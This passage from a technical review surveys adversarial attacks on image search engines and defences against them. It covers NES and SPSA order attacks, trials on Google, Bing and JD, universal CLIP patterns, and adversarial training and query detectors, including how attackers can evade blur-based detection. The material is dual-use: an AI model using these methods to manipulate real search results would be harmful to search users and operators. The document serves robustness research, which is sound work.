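Without distances, the attacker has to score the order from the list alone. The short-range ranking correlation, $\tau_S$, does this by averaging a score over every pair of chosen products. A pair scores +1 if it appears in the order the attacker wants, and −1 if it appears in the opposite order or if either product is missing from the visible list.

Suppose a query returns products 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker wants 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The four pairs containing product 1 are in the right order and the other six are reversed, so the correlation is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. If an altered query returns 1, 5, 4, 3 and omits product 2, six pairs are right and the four containing product 2 count as wrong, which gives 0.2. The correlation is 1 when all five appear in the desired order. In general, the share of pairs that are visible and in the right order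 is $(\tau_S + 1)/2$.

This score penalises both a wrong order and a lost product, so it covers both terms of the white-box loss. Like rank itself, however, it has no useful gradient. One remedy is natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, had used against classifiers. For a score $F$, it estimates the gradient as

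$$\nabla F \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, F(x + \sigma\epsilon_i)$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is a random pattern of pixel changes. The attacker submits $n$ randomly altered copies of the picture, multiplies each pattern by the score it earned and averages the results, so patterns that improved the list count for more.

The random changes make the average score change gradually instead of in jumps. In the circle example, picture B overtakes A when the query passes 20 degrees, so queries at 10 and 12 degrees return the same list. But if the attacker shifts each query at random by up to 15 degrees either way, B comes ahead of A in 17% of the searches around the first query and 23% of those around the second. The attacker can therefore tell from the average score that moving from 10 to 12 degrees is progress.

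Zhou and colleagues compared NES with four alternatives. Random search tries independent patterns and keeps the best. Their Beta method learns which values tend to work for each pixel. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate pictures towards the best ones found so far. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) resembles NES but shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down at random. The table gives the correlations on Stanford Online Products after 1,000 searches, with 50 visible results.

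| Method | 5 products, budget 4 | 5 products, budget 16 | 25 products, budget 4 | 25 products, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.216 | 0.126 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| Beta | 0.233 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| Particle swarm | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| NES | 0.283 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.013 |
| SPSA | 0.287 | 0.303 | 0.130 | 0.103 |

NES and SPSA, the two methods that estimate a gradient, do best at the smaller budget. A bigger budget usually makes this attack worse because large changes push the chosen products off the list, though SPSA is far less affected than the others. Reducing the number of unknowns also helped. With five products, NES improved from 0.192 to 0.283 when it searched for a 32 by 32 pixel pattern and enlarged it to fit the picture.

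The order attack has to start from the unaltered picture, unlike the untargeted attacks that need a random start, because random noise may remove every chosen product from the result list. All nearby queries then score −1, so the attacker can't tell which changes to the picture would improve the score.

The attacker also cannot prepare the perturbation on a surrogate network. On Fashion-MNIST, perturbations that reached correlations between 0.27 and 0.41 on the network they were made for had almost no effect on others, where correlations were 0.02 or less. This held even when the two networks shared an architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. Two networks may both represent a pair of handbags as similar but differ in which of five handbags they rank closest.

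### Trials on Google, Bing and JD

All three teams also attacked commercial engines. Li and colleagues tested Google Images by adding a universal pattern to 100 photographs from the Oxford and Paris collections and comparing the search results before and after. The attack used no feedback from Google. The QAIR trial used Bing Visual Search and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The order attack's main trial was on SnapShop, the image search of the Chinese online shop JD, which returned 50 products by default and allowed free users 500 searches a day. A smaller trial used Bing.

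| Engine | Attack | Budget, out of 255 | Searches per picture | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Images | Universal pattern | Not given | None for feedback | 100 | 62.85% of original results gone |
| Bing | QAIR | About 25 | 33 on average | 1,000 | 98% success |
| JD SnapShop | Order, 10 products | 1 | Up to 100 | 200 | Correlation 0.187 |
| JD SnapShop | Order, 25 products | 1 | Up to 100 | 153 | Correlation 0.039 |
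| Bing | Order, 5 products | 8 | Up to 100 | 105 | Correlation 0.452 |
| Bing | Order, 10 products | 8 | Up to 100 | 95 | Correlation 0.152 |
| Bing | Order, 25 products | 8 | Up to 100 | 93 | Correlation 0.001 |

QAIR's 98% is the most striking figure, but the conditions differed from those of the benchmark tests. The budget was twice as large, and the test photographs came from the collection used to train the surrogate. That surrogate was an ordinary ImageNet network, so the trial did not test surrogates trained on an engine's own lists.

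Bing's size also made it easier for an attack to reach its goal while the results stayed relevant. Li and colleagues note that thousands of pictures in its database may resemble a query, so they raised $K$ to 100. Even so, an attack on a photograph of a common dog breed could replace all 100 results with other photographs of the same breed. Li and colleagues show a failure of this kind but do not report how often it happened. On CUB-200, at least a quarter of attempts had this outcome, which suggests that it may have been common on Bing.

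The Google figure has a similar weakness, since it counts missing pictures, not irrelevant ones. More than a third of the original results also remained after the attack. Li and colleagues show examples in which the new results are plainly wrong, including one where Google's suggested keyword changed from "monochrome" to "tree". Neither trial tested how many results would change if random noise of the same strength were added instead.

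Comparison with random noise matters because live result lists can be very sensitive to small changes in the query image. Before the trial on JD, Zhou and colleagues tried random patterns of several strengths. When pixel values changed by up to 8 levels, usually no more than one of the original top five products was still among the 50 results. At 16 levels, almost none remained. These were informal observations from 50 attempts per strength, but they show that a changed list on JD was poor evidence that a carefully designed attack had done more than random noise would. On Google and Bing, it remains unknown how much the carefully chosen direction of the change contributed.

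The order attack is less open to this objection, because random disruption loses products and lowers the correlation. But its results are modest. On JD, a correlation of 0.187 for ten products means that 59% of the pairs were in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance. For 25 products, the share was 52%. On Bing, the share was 73% for five products, 58% for ten and 50% for 25.

Individual successes may be partly due to luck. If the order of ten products were random, the correlation would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The JD results averaged 0.187 with nearly the same standard deviation, 0.245, and ranged from −0.511 to 0.822. The attack therefore tended to move products toward the desired order but did not reliably control it. In one demonstration with five products, it produced exactly the desired order after 200 searches, which took about three minutes.

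An attacker who ran more searches could probably do better. In the simulations, SPSA used batches of 50 searches to estimate each gradient, so a limit of 100 searches allows only two steps. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 increased the correlation on Fashion-MNIST from 0.292 to 0.407. JD's interface also returned similarity scores, which Zhou and colleagues deliberately ignored to imitate a stricter engine. However, long runs risk detection because an engine can look for a stream of nearly identical queries. There are also some orders that more searches cannot produce. For a photograph of one textbook, JD gave the products in places 22 to 50 the same score, and the attack cannot reorder ties.

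### Later trials

*DAIR* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) attacked Bing Visual Search and the face recognition service Face++. Like QAIR, its method tries to replace all the top results and uses a surrogate to choose which changes to test, but it uses a smoothed score instead of an all-or-nothing goal. According to the paper, the attacks on both services succeeded with several hundred searches, many more than QAIR's average of 33 on Bing.

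By 2025, attackers could do without feedback and still choose what the engine would return. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, made a universal pattern using only CLIP and public photographs. CLIP gives descriptors to both pictures and text, so the attacker can name the target in words. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be its descriptors for pictures and text, $\delta$ the pattern, $y$ the label of photograph $x$ and $y_t$ the target label. The attack tries to make

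$$\cos\big(E_I(x + \delta) - E_I(x),\ E_T(y_t) - E_T(y)\big)$$

larger than the same quantity for every other label. It compares changes in descriptors, not the descriptors themselves, so that the pattern depends less on peculiarities of the photographs used to make it. At each step the attack also scales, rotates and moves the perturbed pictures at random. Without these random transformations, its success rate on four ImageNet classifiers fell from between 63% and 85% to between 0.4% and 12%.

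Xu and colleagues submitted 100 perturbed photographs by hand to each of four search engines and judged what kind of object came back. The target was "hen" and the perturbation budget was 16. The table compares their attack, UnivIntruder, with the range for four older transfer attacks.

| Engine | UnivIntruder | Older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 6–12% |
| Baidu | 84% | 9–23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 7–16% |
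| JD | 79% | 7–21% |

For one photograph of a squirrel monkey, Google's results showed a Wyandotte, a breed of chicken. These rates also count objects that resemble the target or belong to a similar category. When only the exact target counted, the rate was still above 40% on every engine.

This is better evidence of harm than a count of missing pictures because it concerns what the new results show. The success is also surprising for a targeted attack on hidden networks, because the altered flower failed completely on VGG-16. However, the goal here is much broader, since any hen counts as a success, whereas the flower had to retrieve the results of one particular photograph. The pattern is also sometimes noticeable. In a separate test, GPT-4o noticed both the original object and the hen in 24% of pictures and described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer.

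Old success rates are a poor guide to how today's engines would respond. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that some of their pictures might stop working after a few days because Bing updated its engine so often. They had chosen Bing because it was the only image search engine they could query automatically. Microsoft closed that route on August 11, 2025, when it retired the Bing Search APIs, which let programs query the engine (PPC Land, *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*, 2025). An attack that requires dozens of searches per picture now needs another way to run them, while one prepared entirely on CLIP requires only a single upload.

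## Training retrieval models to resist attack

The owner of a search engine can train its network so that small pixel changes have less effect on the ranking. The usual method is adversarial training, which perturbs the training pictures against the network as it learns. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta;\,\theta)\Big]$$

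The inner step of adversarial training is an attack such as PGD, which raises the training loss within the perturbation budget. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss. Mądry and colleagues made adversarial training a standard defence for classifiers, but it can fail badly on networks that learn distances.

### Why training can collapse

In the earlier circle example, the query is at 0 degrees, a matching picture is at 10 and a non-matching one is at 80. The triplet loss with a margin of 0.2 is zero, because the non-match is already much farther from the query than the match is. If an attack can turn each descriptor by up to 40 degrees, the worst it can do is turn the query to 40 degrees, the match to −30 and the non-match to 40. The match is then at a distance of 1.15 from the query and the non-match at 0, so the loss is 1.35.

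The network can lower that loss by learning features that resist the attack, but it is easier to give every picture the same descriptor. All distances are then zero, so the loss is exactly 0.2 for every triplet and no perturbation can raise it. The training loss has fallen from 1.35 to 0.2, but the search engine is useless. This shortcut does not work for a classifier, which would get most labels wrong if it gave every picture the same output.

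Zhou and colleagues ran into this collapse when they applied the standard method directly to image ranking. They proposed two defences that avoid it by changing the goal of the training attack.

### The embedding-shifted triplet

Every attack on a ranking has to move a descriptor. The first defence therefore trains the network on pictures whose descriptors have moved as far as possible, in any direction:

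1. For each picture $x$ in a triplet, PGD finds the perturbation within the budget that maximises $d(x + r, x)$.
2. The perturbed pictures $\tilde q$, $\tilde c_p$ and $\tilde c_n$ replace the originals.
3. The network takes an ordinary training step on $L = \max\big(0,\ \beta + d(\tilde q, \tilde c_p) - d(\tilde q, \tilde c_n)\big)$.

This avoided collapse, but the networks learned slowly and searched poorly. The gradients explain why. With $v_q$, $v_p$ and $v_n$ for the three descriptors, a non-zero triplet loss has

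$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_p} = \frac{v_p - v_q}{\lVert v_p - v_q\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_n} = \frac{v_q - v_n}{\lVert v_q - v_n\rVert}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the match towards the query and pushes the non-match away from it. Both directions depend on the query's position, which the attack has changed. For example, if the attack turns the query from 0 to −100 degrees and the non-match from 80 to −20, pushing the non-match away from the query moves it towards 0 degrees, where the unperturbed query and its match lie. Zhou and colleagues call this a misleading gradient.

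The defence also wastes training pictures. If the match in this example turns to −90 degrees, as the query did, it is close to the query again. The loss is then zero, and the network learns nothing from a triplet it needed to learn from.

### The anti-collapse triplet

The second defence leaves the query alone and pulls the other two pictures together:

$$(r_p, r_n) = \arg\min_{r_p,\, r_n}\ \lVert h(c_p + r_p) - h(c_n + r_n) \rVert$$

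The network then takes a training step on the triplet loss for $q$, $c_p + r_p$ and $c_n + r_n$. In the example, the match and the non-match could meet at 45 degrees. They would then be equally far from the query, so the loss would equal the margin, 0.2.

By the triangle inequality, the two pictures' distances to the query can't differ by more than the distance between the pictures. The loss is therefore at most the margin plus the distance between the pictures, which the attack makes as small as it can. A network that gives every picture the same descriptor has a loss equal to the margin, 0.2, so collapsing doesn't help. The network can lower the loss only by learning features that keep the two pictures apart.

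The gradients also point in the right direction. Because the query stays at 0 degrees, training pulls the match back towards the query, its true neighbour, and pushes the non-match away. When the match and non-match coincide, their effects on the query cancel out.

### What the two defences achieve

On the CUB-200 bird photographs, an undefended ResNet-18 had a Recall@1 of 53.9% for unperturbed queries. The embedding-shifted triplet cut this to 8.5% and the anti-collapse triplet to 27.5%. An attacker with a budget of 8, trying to push a picture down the list for one query, moved it to percentile 100 on the undefended network, 97.9 with the first defence and 37.7 with the second. The first defence therefore removed most of the network's accuracy and gave almost no protection. The second gave real protection, but the attack still moved the picture past the two-thousandth place in a test set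 of nearly 6,000.

To compare defences across many attacks, Zhou and colleagues defined the Empirical Robustness Score. It converts ten attack results to points from 0 to 100 and averages them. Here is the calculation for the anti-collapse network on CUB-200:

| Attack | Result | Conversion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a stored picture | Percentile 15.5 | 2 × result | 31.0 |
| Lower a stored picture | Percentile 37.7 | 100 − result | 62.3 |
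| Raise a picture by changing the query | Percentile 15.1 | 2 × result | 30.2 |
| Lower a picture by changing the query | Percentile 32.2 | 100 − result | 67.8 |
| Match a random target picture | Cosine 0.472 | 100 × (1 − result) | 52.8 |
| Move the query's descriptor | Distance 0.821 | 100 × (1 − result/2) | 59.0 |
| Same attack, effect on the top result | Recall@1 11.1% | None | 11.1 |
| Bring non-matches closer than matches | Recall@1 9.4% | None | 9.4 |
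| Move the query to its nearest non-match | Recall@1 14.9% | None | 14.9 |
| Push the first result out of the top four | 1.0% stay | None | 1.0 |
| **Average** | | | **33.9** |

The raising attacks count double because a random picture starts near the 50th percentile. All the attacks are white-box and leave out complications such as keeping other results in place. Zhou and colleagues reason that a network that withstands these simple attacks should also withstand harder ones, such as universal or black-box attacks.

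The next table covers all five collections. Each cell lists results for the undefended network, the embedding-shifted triplet and the anti-collapse triplet, in that order.

| Pictures | Budget | Recall@1, clean | Percentile after lowering | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 77 | 99.0 / 98.3 / 98.6 | 69.9 / 36.0 / 7.6 | 13.3 / 40.5 / 78.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 77 | 87.6 / 78.6 / 79.4 | 95.0 / 32.7 / 11.3 | 4.5 / 36.4 / 67.7 |
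| Birds (CUB-200) | 8 | 53.9 / 8.5 / 27.5 | 100.0 / 97.9 / 37.7 | 3.8 / 5.3 / 33.9 |
| Cars (CARS196) | 8 | 62.5 / 30.7 / 43.4 | 100.0 / 98.1 / 32.2 | 3.6 / 7.3 / 38.6 |
| Products (Stanford Online Products) | 8 | 62.9 / 46.0 / 47.5 | 99.3 / 43.6 / 10.5 | 4.0 / 31.7 / 50.8 |

The anti-collapse triplet is better on every measure. It has a negligible effect on clean accuracy for digits. The loss is largest for birds, where clean accuracy falls by nearly half. The bird and car tests are harder than the others because they use species and car models that were not in the training data.

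Because the score averages such different measures, it can hide poor results on some of them. On CUB-200, the anti-collapse network gets most of its 33.9 points by limiting how far things move, while the share of queries with a correct first result falls to between 9% and 15% under attack. A collapsed network can even outscore one that retrieves better. When Zhou and colleagues trained with the embedding-shifted triplet and a different way of choosing non-matches, no attack could move a descriptor by more than about 0.013 on average, yet attacked queries reached a cosine of 1.000 with random targets, so nearly all the descriptors must have been in the same place. That network scored 20.6 with a Recall@1 of 6.3% on clean queries, while the anti-collapse network in the same test scored 12.6 with a Recall@1 of 18.5%. The score is therefore only meaningful alongside clean accuracy.

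Zhou and colleagues also tested their explanation of why the first defence does badly, and two results fit it. Leaving the query unperturbed, which should remove most misleading gradients, raised the score on CUB-200 from 5.3 to 26.6 and Recall@1 from 8.5% to 13.6%. Widening the margin from 0.2 to 0.8, which keeps more triplets contributing to the loss, raised the score on Fashion-MNIST from 36.4 to 63.9. A third variant, which directly penalised any movement of descriptors, cut the movement on Fashion-MNIST to 0.022 but scored 59.0, less than the anti-collapse triplet's 67.7, perhaps because a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all distances.

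More robust variants of the anti-collapse method were usually less accurate. On CUB-200, one way of choosing triplets gave a Recall@1 of 20.3% and a robustness score of 39.4, while another gave a Recall@1 of 39.4% and a score of 24.2. Replacing PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method greatly reduced the computation needed for training and raised Recall@1 from 27.5% to 31.4%, but lowered the robustness score from 33.9 to 18.9.

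### Choosing how hard the examples should be

The anti-collapse triplet fixes the difficulty of its training examples, since the attack stops when the match and the non-match meet. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, made that difficulty adjustable. The hardness of a triplet is

$$H = d(q, c_p) - d(q, c_n)$$

which is negative when the match is closer. Their method, hardness manipulation, perturbs a triplet until $H$ reaches a chosen level and then stops. If that level is the triplet's own hardness, nothing changes and the result is ordinary training. If it is the highest level the attack can reach, the result is the full min-max method, with its risk of collapse.

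The hardness level can come from a harder unperturbed triplet or from a formula. The Gradual Adversary family of formulas raises the level during training, so the network learns to search before it faces stronger attacks. Zhou and Patel also add a loss term that preserves the structure within each class across clean and perturbed pictures. They report that the method far outperforms earlier defences in robustness, training speed and clean accuracy.

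*Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* argues that hardness manipulation avoids collapse only by limiting the strength of its perturbations, which leaves the network less robust than it could be. The paper proposes a training method meant to allow stronger perturbations without collapse.

### Giving hash codes a fixed target

Hashing models offer another way around the problem, because a defender can compute a target code for each picture, much like the label a classifier is trained to predict. In 2021, Xunguang Wang, Zheng Zhang, Guangming Lu and Yong Xu published the first adversarial training method for deep hashing, which later papers call ATRDH, in *Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing*. A small network learns a prototype code for each label, and the method perturbs each training picture towards the prototype code of a randomly chosen label.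 It then trains the hashing model to restore the right similarities between the perturbed pictures and the originals.

Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, see two weaknesses in this. A randomly chosen target may give a weak attack, and the loss does not draw perturbed pictures tightly towards their own class. Their center-guided adversarial training (CgAT) uses a "center code", $b^\star$, for both jobs. CgAT computes it from the training pictures with essentially the same formula as the pharos code described earlier. The attack runs seven PGD steps with a budget of 8 to push the picture's code away from $b^\star$. Training then pulls it back by minimising

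$$L = L_{\text{ori}} - \frac{\lambda}{K}\, {b^\star}^\top f(\tilde x)$$

summed over the training pictures, where $L_{\text{ori}}$ is the hashing model's usual loss on clean pictures and $f(\tilde x)$ is the output for the perturbed one. The method updates the stored codes after every batch, so the targets move as the model improves.

The "mainstay code" in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (SAAT) also comes from this formula. The three codes differ only in how they weight the relevant pictures. CgAT typically weights them all equally, while the other two give more weight to pictures that share more labels with the original. SAAT also adds a small penalty for outputs that are far from +1 or −1. Because the codes are so similar, the pharos attack targets almost exactly the failures that both defences train against, which makes it an especially demanding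 test for them.

### How stronger attacks lower the claims

The CgAT paper tests undefended models, ATRDH and CgAT in the same way. The table gives mAP for 32-bit codes with a budget of 8, and each cell lists the scores for no defence, ATRDH and CgAT, in that order. "Center attack" is CgAT's own training attack, run for 100 smaller steps.

| Queries | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
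| Clean | 84.0 / 76.7 / 77.1 | 82.2 / 70.4 / 72.1 | 60.5 / 48.0 / 54.1 |
| HAG | 26.7 / 38.2 / 49.9 | 17.2 / 47.2 / 64.6 | 9.2 / 29.2 / 47.4 |
| SDHA | 19.3 / 39.2 / 53.4 | 17.8 / 46.1 / 64.2 | 10.1 / 29.5 / 40.4 |
| Center attack | 17.0 / 28.0 / 37.9 | 9.9 / 30.8 / 54.4 | 8.9 / 22.6 / 34.2 |

CgAT scores higher than ATRDH in every comparison, including on clean queries, but the center attack lowers both methods' scores. On NUS-WIDE, ATRDH's mAP is about 46 under the older attacks and 31 under the center attack. On FLICKR-25K, CgAT's score falls from about 50 to 38.

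A weak attack can also distort a comparison between defences. Wang and colleagues report that CgAT improves on ATRDH by 18.6 points on FLICKR-25K under SDHA, averaged over three code lengths. More than half of the combined gain comes from 64-bit codes, where SDHA left CgAT's mAP at 69.9. HAG cut the same model's mAP to 50.9, so more damaging changes existed than the ones SDHA found. Under the center attack, CgAT leads by 10 points on this collection with 32-bit codes.

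The pharos attack of Wang and colleagues reduced ATRDH's mAP to 33.8 on FLICKR-25K, 42.2 on NUS-WIDE and 21.4 on MS-COCO, five to seven points below the best earlier attack on each. Testing with SDHA alone would have overstated ATRDH's robustness even more for the hashing method DCH. On NUS-WIDE, a DCH model trained with ATRDH scored 46.3 under SDHA, 29.5 under HAG and 21.7 under the pharos attack. With CSQ, whose codes gather around fixed class centres, ATRDH gave no protection against HAG. The model trained with ATRDH scored 18.3, compared with 19.9 for the undefended model and 46.3 for the one trained with CgAT.

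SAAT's advantage over ATRDH depends on the data and the code length. On NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes, SAAT had a higher mAP under HAG (52.7, compared with 41.9 for ATRDH) but a lower clean mAP (60.5, compared with 64.6 for ATRDH and 77.5 for the undefended model). On FLICKR-25K under HAG, SAAT scored lower than ATRDH with 16-bit codes (38.1 to 41.9) but higher with 64-bit codes (60.9 to 44.1). Under its own attack, SAAT led ATRDH by an average of 6.7 points on FLICKR-25K, 11.6 on NUS-WIDE and 8.7 on MS-COCO.

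Targeted attacks also became weaker. With 32-bit codes, SAAT cut the t-MAP of its own targeted attack from 74.0 to 39.4 on NUS-WIDE and from 58.0 to 36.3 on MS-COCO, but only from 88.9 to 76.5 on FLICKR-25K. It is unclear how much of the remaining scores is due to the attack, because unattacked queries can also have a high t-MAP when pictures have several labels, and the paper does not report their t-MAP.

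Neither paper compares CgAT with SAAT. Both report results for VGG-11 models trained with the hashing method DPSH on NUS-WIDE. On clean queries, SAAT scored 76.7 and CgAT scored 72.1. Under their own attacks, they scored 44.4 and 54.4 respectively. The two methods seem to balance performance on clean queries against robustness differently, but other details of the tests may differ. Xunguang Wang is an author of all three defences and of the pharos attack, so an independent test would be valuable.

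### Tracing pictures to their source

In *ARIA*, Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) defended image provenance search, which is closer to real use than benchmarks based on bird species or photo labels. It matches a picture found online to a trusted original, so that a reader can see where the picture came from and whether someone has altered it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards group, proposes perceptual hashes for this purpose and recommends computing them on users' devices. As with NeuralHash, attackers could then obtain the network.

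ARIA trains with a contrastive loss. Each batch has $N$ pictures in two versions each, for instance an original and a compressed or edited copy. For picture $i$ and its other version $j$, the loss is

$$\log \sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(\frac{s_{ik} - s_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the cosine similarity between the descriptors of pictures $i$ and $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss is low when the two versions are much more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch. Before each update, up to three PGD steps perturb all the pictures to raise it.

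This is the full min-max method, and it worked without collapse. One possible reason is that the network had already learned retrieval before adversarial training began. Another is that the loss compares each image with a whole batch. If all descriptors coincide, every cosine is equal and the loss is $\log(2N-1)$, the same as for random guessing, whereas the loss of a collapsed triplet network is only the margin.

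Li and colleagues tested ARIA on pictures from PSBattles, a collection of photographs and their edited versions, mixed with two million other pictures. The attacks used a budget of 8 and ran for 50 steps. The attacked pictures were saved as JPEG files before the search, as a real attacker's would be. The table gives Recall@1 without and with the attack.

| Network | Edited copies | Compressed or distorted copies | Both changes |
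|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier provenance model | 80.1 → 0.0 | 74.1 → 0.0 | 55.3 → 0.0 |
| Undefended, same training pictures as ARIA | 88.6 → 0.4 | 97.8 → 1.3 | 84.7 → 1.0 |
| ARIA, training budget 2 | 90.8 → 81.0 | 97.3 → 79.0 | 87.3 → 63.0 |
| ARIA, training budget 4 | 91.6 → 85.1 | 96.4 → 83.0 | 86.7 → 69.7 |
| ARIA, training budget 8 | 90.4 → 85.5 | 94.2 → 83.7 | 83.1 → 69.3 |

The paper's abstract compares ARIA's 91.6% and 85.1% with the earlier model's 80.1% and 0.0%. The undefended network in the second row is a fairer baseline for clean accuracy, because it was trained on the same million pictures. Compared with that network, ARIA with a training budget of 4 scores three points higher on edited copies and 1.4 points lower on distorted ones. Under attack, ARIA is much more accurate than either baseline.

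Robustness probably reduces accuracy only slightly in copy detection because the task is easier. A copy is usually much closer to its original than anything else in the database, so its descriptor can shift somewhat before another image ranks higher. Two photographs of the same bird species can differ far more than two photographs of different species taken from the same angle, so a much smaller shift can change the ranking when the task is to match species.

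Retrieval accuracy fell much more for a stricter kind of provenance search. OSCAR-Net is meant to match compressed copies but reject edited ones, so that a doctored photograph isn't shown with the original's credentials. An attacker therefore tries to make an edited picture match. With a training budget of 8, ARIA raised the recall measure for correct rejection under attack from 22.9% to 66.3%, but Recall@1 for legitimate copies fell from 66.4% to 38.1%. Making the network insensitive to an attacker's tiny pixel changes conflicts with keeping it sensitive to small edits.

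Li and colleagues also protected the comparison network that highlights what has changed between a picture and its original. The undefended version's precision in recognising edits fell from 96.4% to 0.6% under attack. The most robust version scored 95.5% on clean pictures and 90.7% under attack.

Adversarial training may also make forged matches easier to spot. Li and colleagues started with a plain grey picture and changed it without any limit until its hash matched a chosen photograph's. On an ordinary network, the result looked like meaningless texture, but on ARIA it roughly showed the shapes in the photograph. This could also harm privacy, since anyone who obtains a hash and the network might learn more about the original.

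### The price and the limits

Besides lower clean accuracy, the main drawback of adversarial training is longer training time, because every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With two steps, ARIA took 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, and with three it took 2.3 times as long. Li and colleagues found that one step made training unstable. CgAT and SAAT use seven steps. Zhou and colleagues specify 32 steps for their attacks, which could multiply the computation by about 30. Searching with the trained network requires no extra computation.

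For colour photographs, all these defences used budgets of 8 or less in training and in their main tests. Several attacks in earlier sections, including QAIR's on Bing, used budgets between 16 and 32. Of these defences, only ARIA has results at such budgets. In a small test with 500 other pictures in the database, its network trained with a budget of 8 had a Recall@1 of 97.8% on unattacked copies, 60.0% at a budget of 16 and 15.4% at 32. Perturbations of 32 are easier to see, but nobody looks at each picture in an automatic system.

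The tests also leave black-box attacks largely unexplored. Zhou and colleagues expect black-box attacks to fail on a network that already withstands white-box attacks, but they leave this question to future work. The anti-collapse ResNet-18 for birds does not yet withstand white-box attacks, which still cut its Recall@1 from 27.5% to between 9% and 15%.

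## Detecting attack queries and limiting what the engine reveals

The owner of a search engine can also add defences around the network without changing it. This avoids the loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, but it can make legitimate searches worse in other ways.

### Changing the picture before the search

Resizing, blurring and JPEG compression disturb fine detail, where most perturbations are, so they can work well against an attacker who did not expect them. In the PIRE experiments, shrinking queries to half size undid most of the attack, but it also lowered mAP on untouched queries by about 13 points, so an engine that shrank every picture would worsen results for ordinary searches.

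An attacker who expects the change can build it into the optimisation. If $t$ is a randomly chosen change, such as resizing to a random size, the attacker minimises the average loss over many such changes:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x+\delta))\big]$$

At each step, PGD tries a few changes and averages their gradients. The attacker doesn't know which size the engine will pick, but doesn't need to if the perturbation works at most sizes. The universal patterns were trained at random sizes for the same reason. Compression is slightly harder to handle because it rounds numbers and so has no useful gradient. The attacker can run the real compression, then compute the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation.

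*Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) provides the best evidence on blur. It tests a detector that flags a picture if blurring it changes the hash layer's outputs too much. When attackers did not know about the detector, it missed at most 27% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary pictures. Attackers who knew about it, and had a large perturbation budget of 32, added a loss term that kept the outputs similar before and after blurring. The detector then caught only 0.4% to 3.4% of attacks, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary pictures. These attacked pictures were less sensitive to blur than ordinary photographs, so blurring every query before hashing would probably not have stopped them either.

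An attacker who learns from result lists doesn't need to know how the engine transforms its input, because the lists already reflect the transformation. On CUB-200, Li and colleagues found that QAIR succeeded more often than older query attacks against a model that does this.

### Detecting a single suspicious query

Xiao and colleagues turned to detection after a low-compute form of adversarial training failed on their CIFAR-10 hashing model. Its best version had an mAP of only 13.0 under a 100-step attack, and clean mAP fell from 85.4 to 76.9. Their detector sets its thresholds using ordinary pictures, so it needs no examples of attacks. It takes three measurements of each query and rejects the query if any of them crosses its threshold.

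The first is the average Hamming distance between the query's code and the codes of its top results. An untargeted attack such as HAG pushes the code away from its own class without aiming at another. Suppose the attack flips all 64 bits of a code. If the original code differed from another class's code in $D$ bits, the new one differs from it in $64 - D$. With many classes, $D$ averages about 32 with a standard deviation of 4, so the new distance is also about 32 and almost always between 20 and 44. An ordinary query's top results are usually much closer.

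The second measurement is the gap between the network's outputs and the bits they round to:

$$\sum_i \lvert b_i - f_i \rvert$$

An ordinary picture might have outputs of 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.9, whose distances from the nearer of 1 and −1 add up to 0.7. A targeted attack such as DHTA takes many steps to match a code and may push all four outputs to 0.99 or −0.99, for a total of 0.04. The detector flags images with a suspiciously small total. The third measurement is the blur test.

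The table gives the percentage of attacks missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attackers had a budget of 8 and did not know about the detector.

| Pictures | Untargeted, blur test only | Untargeted, all three | Targeted, blur test only | Targeted, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 26.9 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| MS-COCO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

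The extra measurements help most against targeted attacks, whose perturbations survive blurring better. But a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a public search engine. If an engine receives a million searches a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, the detector stops nearly all the attacks but also rejects about 50,000 legitimate searches. The rate could be higher in practice, since a photograph of something that isn't in the database may also be far from all the results.

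Xiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about all three measurements and tried to evade them by aiming for the code of a real picture, widening the gap between outputs and bits, and keeping the outputs stable under blur. With a budget of 32 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 95.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 88.2% on ImageNet, but only 62.0% on NUS-WIDE and 46.5% on MS-COCO. In the setting that evaded detection best, the detector caught about 40% of attacks, but only about 45% of attempts still produced a working picture.

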